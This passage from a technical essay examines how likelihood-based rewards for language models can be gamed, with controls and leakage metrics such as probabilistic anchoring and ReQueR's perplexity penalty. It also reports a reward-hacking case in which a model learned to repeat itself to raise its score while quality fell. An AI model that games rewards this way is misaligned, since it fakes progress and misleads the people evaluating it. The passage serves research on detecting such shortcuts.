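Any gain in probability is matched by an equal loss among other outputs, and finding which outputs lost probability is often the quickest way to understand the gain. For a one-token answer, a program can list every possible next token with its probability before and after adding the context. In the earlier yes-or-no example, such a list showed that the newline had lost probability.

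For longer answers, one can generate outputs with and without the context and sort them into groups. Suppose the right answer, "42", makes up 360 of 1,000 outputs without the context and 600 with it. If wrong answers fall by 240, the context has helped. If polite introductions fall by 240, it has mostly changed the format. If the drop is in outputs such as "forty-two", the model was already giving the right answer in a different form.

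Sampling cannot show which answers lost probability when a very unlikely answer gained it. When the earlier 200-token answer became about 50,000 times as likely, the total probability lost by other answers was far too small to detect in 1,000 outputs. One can instead follow the reference answer token by token and list which alternative tokens lost probability at each step. This covers only the choices along that one answer, not other good answers that begin differently.

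A context can lower the probability of wrong answers without helping the model understand the question. For example, a phrase that made "42" more likely after every question would take probability from wrong answers when 42 is correct, but from right answers when it isn't. Testing the context with the shuffled answers would reveal this bias.

### Contexts that draw out what the model knows

A content-free context can legitimately pass all these tests, because it can change how the model uses the question and its knowledge. A baseline prompt does not always get the best answer the model can give, so a fixed phrase can make the right answer more likely and matched wrong answers less likely on many questions.

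The placeholder in Li and colleagues' experiment may be a small example. It stated only that the reasoning was masked, but the smaller Qwen3 model answered 41.8% of the questions correctly with it and 37.9% with nothing in its place. For the larger model, the difference was 0.4 points. The prefilling experiment described earlier shows that it can be hard to separate the effect of format from better use of knowledge, since part of the increase in accuracy came from making the reply start with a valid answer letter.

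Researchers can use invented facts as a control. Suppose they make up a list of people, give each person two possible birth years, and choose one of the two at random as the right answer. No model can predict their choice better than chance. For any fixed context, the expected difference between the right year's gain and the wrong year's gain is zero, because both choices are equally likely and swapping the years reverses the sign of the difference.

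If a fixed phrase gives a positive average difference on real questions and about zero on invented ones, it has probably helped the model use something it learned in training. A clearly positive result on the invented questions would suggest a fault in the test, such as a context that contains the answers. The control cannot distinguish general knowledge from memorized test questions, since the model could have learned either in training.

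In training, this kind of gain is a real but limited improvement. A model that gets a higher reward by adding a useful phrase makes better use of what it learned, but it has not necessarily reasoned about the question.

### Contexts written for one question

To search for exploits directly, researchers could look for one text that raises a likelihood-based reward on every question, much as they have searched for universal triggers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not report such a search in their comparison of rewards, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* tests for shortcuts in a related score. The paper keeps the scoring model fixed and separate from the models under test, so all their gains are relative to the same baseline.

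Even a thorough search that found no universal context would give little evidence about training, because a universal context has to work on every question, while a model in training can write a new one for each question. It can list plausible answers to the question or state one of them. The table shows how this could change the probabilities of ten candidate answers that each start at 0.001.

| | Baseline | Context lists all ten | Context states the right one |
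|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Gain of the right answer in nats | | 4.6 | 6.9 |

The list makes each candidate 100 times as likely. That is the largest factor by which all ten can rise together, because their baseline probabilities sum to 0.01. The list produces two thirds of the log-probability gain that stating the right answer would, even though it doesn't favor any of the ten. If the reward is based on plain probability, the list receives about a tenth of the reward for stating the answer.

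If a context merely lists candidate answers, a matched wrong answer can reveal this only if it is also on the list. The right and wrong answers then gain equally in likelihood, so the difference in gains is zero. If the wrong answer is missing from the context, the right answer appears to gain far more. Researchers therefore have to choose the wrong answers after reading the context, or have a program extract them from it.

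Narrowing thousands of possible answers to ten that include the right one takes some knowledge of the question, so a list is not necessarily a trick. A log-probability reward gives credit for this narrowing, and it may also teach models to keep several answers open. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama models on log-probability and on plain probability. The models were about equally accurate when they always picked the most likely token. When they drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, the log-probability model solved 34.7% of the competition problems and the plain-probability model solved 41.4%.

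A context that states the answer is harder to judge. *GeneralThinker* treats a higher likelihood of the right answer as a sign that the reasoning supports it. This is reasonable if the model wrote the reasoning from the question alone, because it had to find the answer before stating it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the final line of the reasoning kept most of the benefit, so much of the value of reasoning may lie in its conclusion. But if the writer had already seen the answer, the same line would raise the answer's likelihood just as much without being evidence of reasoning. No test of the answer's probability can distinguish these cases, so the tester has to know whether the writer could see the answer.

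Some methods, such as P2S, described by Yang and colleagues, generate reasoning from both the question and the reference answer. P2S then filters the reasoning and keeps the version that makes the reference answer most likely. Unless the filter removes reasoning that gives away the answer, this selection would tend to favor reasoning that simply contains it.

### Likelihood gains as a sign of leakage

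Two methods from 2026 treat a large rise in the answer's likelihood as a warning. One applies to training data made by giving a model a question and its answer and having it write reasoning that connects them. Other models then learn from this reasoning, although they will not see the answer when they reason on their own.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how much such reasoning gives away with a score they call probabilistic anchoring. If ℓ₀ is the answer's average log-probability per token after the question alone, and ℓ₁ is the same average after the question and the reasoning, the score is

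(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) / (−ℓ₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1

This score is the share of the model's initial uncertainty about the answer that the reasoning removes, so it is 1 when the reasoning makes the answer certain. In the "42" example, the helpful context raises the total log-probability from −1.02 to −0.38, which gives a score of 0.63.

The researchers calibrated the score with texts whose effect they could predict. Reasoning written without access to the answer marked the low end of the scale, and a copy of the answer in place of the reasoning marked the high end. They also took terms from the answer and added them, in no particular order, to ordinary reasoning. This made the answer easier to predict, even though the added terms contained no derivation.

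They then compared ways of asking for the reasoning. On a scale adjusted with these reference texts, reasoning from a plain request scored 52.3 for how much it raised the answer's likelihood. Telling the model not to reveal the answer lowered the score only to 50.6, and a sterner version of the instruction lowered it to 49.4. Asking for an abstract plan first, such as "calculate the ratio" with no numbers, lowered it to 40.8. Qwen3-8B scored 56.3 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended questions, after training on the planned reasoning, compared with 50.8 after training on reasoning from the plain request. The reasoning that raised the answer's likelihood less was better training material, although the plan also changed other features of the reasoning.

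Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning also makes the answer more predictable, so they treat only unusually high scores as suspicious. But format alone can produce a high score. In the digit example, describing the sentence pattern gives no information about the digit, yet it raises the log-probability from −8.54 to −2.39, for a score of 0.72.

The other method penalizes leakage during training. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a model to rewrite questions so that other models could answer them more easily. Their system, ReQueR, rewards a rewrite if the other model answers correctly, but subtracts a penalty if

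perplexity of the answer after the original question / perplexity after the rewritten question

exceeds a set threshold. A third model computes both perplexities, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The logarithm of this ratio is essentially the answer's average gain per token, so the penalty applies when that gain is too large.

Without the penalty, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly at first and later declined. On two mathematics benchmarks, three models scored 0.6 to 2.2 points lower with rewrites from the version trained without the penalty. This suggests the penalty prevents some shortcuts, though its effect on final accuracy is modest.

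Perplexity averages over the answer's tokens, so the penalty can miss a leak in a long answer. In the ten-token digit example, a rewrite that reveals only the digit lowers the perplexity by a factor of 1.26, while a rewrite that only describes the sentence pattern lowers it by a factor of 1.85. With a threshold of 1.5, the penalty would apply to the harmless rewrite but not to the one that leaks the digit. Short numerical answers with no template are less prone to this error.

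The rewriting model in ReQueR sees only the question, so it can give away an answer only by solving the problem itself. That would be a success in *GeneralThinker*, but it defeats ReQueR's purpose, which is to help other models solve problems, including models stronger than the rewriter.

### When reasoning lowers the score

A model's own reasoning can also make the reference answer less likely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two models of about three billion parameters on four datasets, two with short mathematical answers and two with long answers. On the short answers, rewards based on log-probability first shortened the reasoning, but its length later recovered. The Llama model ended with about 299 tokens of reasoning on competition problems, down from 327 before training.

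On long answers, such as the proofs described earlier, the reasoning almost disappeared. On a set of general instructions, the same model's reasoning shrank from 134 tokens to 14. Training on plain probability barely changed the reasoning or the score on proofs.

Before training, the reference answer was more likely directly after the question than after the model's own reasoning. The reasoning therefore had a negative average gain, and a model could raise its reward by writing less of it. The reasoning was not necessarily bad, since the model may have been unused to giving such an answer after a block of reasoning.

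To test that explanation, the researchers first trained the model to produce reference answers after reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. When they then applied the log-probability rewards on proofs, the reasoning still shrank, but it settled at about 100 to 200 tokens. This suggests that the unfamiliar layout caused part of the problem. However, the longer reasoning did not make the reference proofs more likely than direct training did. Penalizing short reasoning also kept it longer, but lowered the score.

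Another check is whether the likelihood of the reference answer depends on which sample of reasoning precedes it. For each question, one can average the answer's log-probabilities across samples, or average its probabilities and then take the logarithm. The second result is always at least as high, and the two are equal only if the answer is equally likely after every sample. For the Llama model trained with the log-probability reward on proofs, both were −1.1124 per token, so the choice of sample made almost no difference. On competition problems they were −0.79 and −0.68, so the answer's likelihood did vary with the sample.

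These comparisons do not include the likelihood of matched wrong answers. For short answers, the share of problems solved is a separate check on whether the model improved, but the proofs have no such check.

### When the model also writes the scored text

All of these tests assume a fixed reference answer. If the model is rewarded for the likelihood of its own response, it can choose both the context and the text that the program scores. Normalization prevents a context from raising the likelihood of every answer, but the model can still get a high score by finding one highly predictable response.

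*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* gives the example described earlier, in which responses became more predictable as their quality fell. Qwen3-1.7B had to answer requests while following rules that a program could check, such as including exactly five numbers. Training also rewarded it slightly for responses to which its original version assigned a high likelihood given the request without the rules. The model learned to repeat itself, and the share of distinct pairs among neighboring tokens fell from 0.713 to 0.177. It also followed the rules in 36.8% of cases instead of 22.2%, so judging it by the rule checker alone would have suggested an improvement.

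An open-ended request has no single right answer, so a matched wrong answer is little help here. The paper instead compares the response with two that the original model wrote before training, one with the rules and one without. It scores both given the request alone and uses the scores as the lower and upper limits of a range. A response that scores within the range gets the bonus if it satisfies at least one rule. A response below the range gets only the reward for following the rules, and one above it gets nothing, even if it follows them all.

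With this range, the model followed the rules in 28.8% of cases, and quality stayed close to its original level, at 4.01 out of 10. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and the average response grew from 550 to 780 tokens. Without the lower limit, the model followed the rules in 43.0% of cases, but quality fell to 2.16 and responses shrank to 106 tokens.
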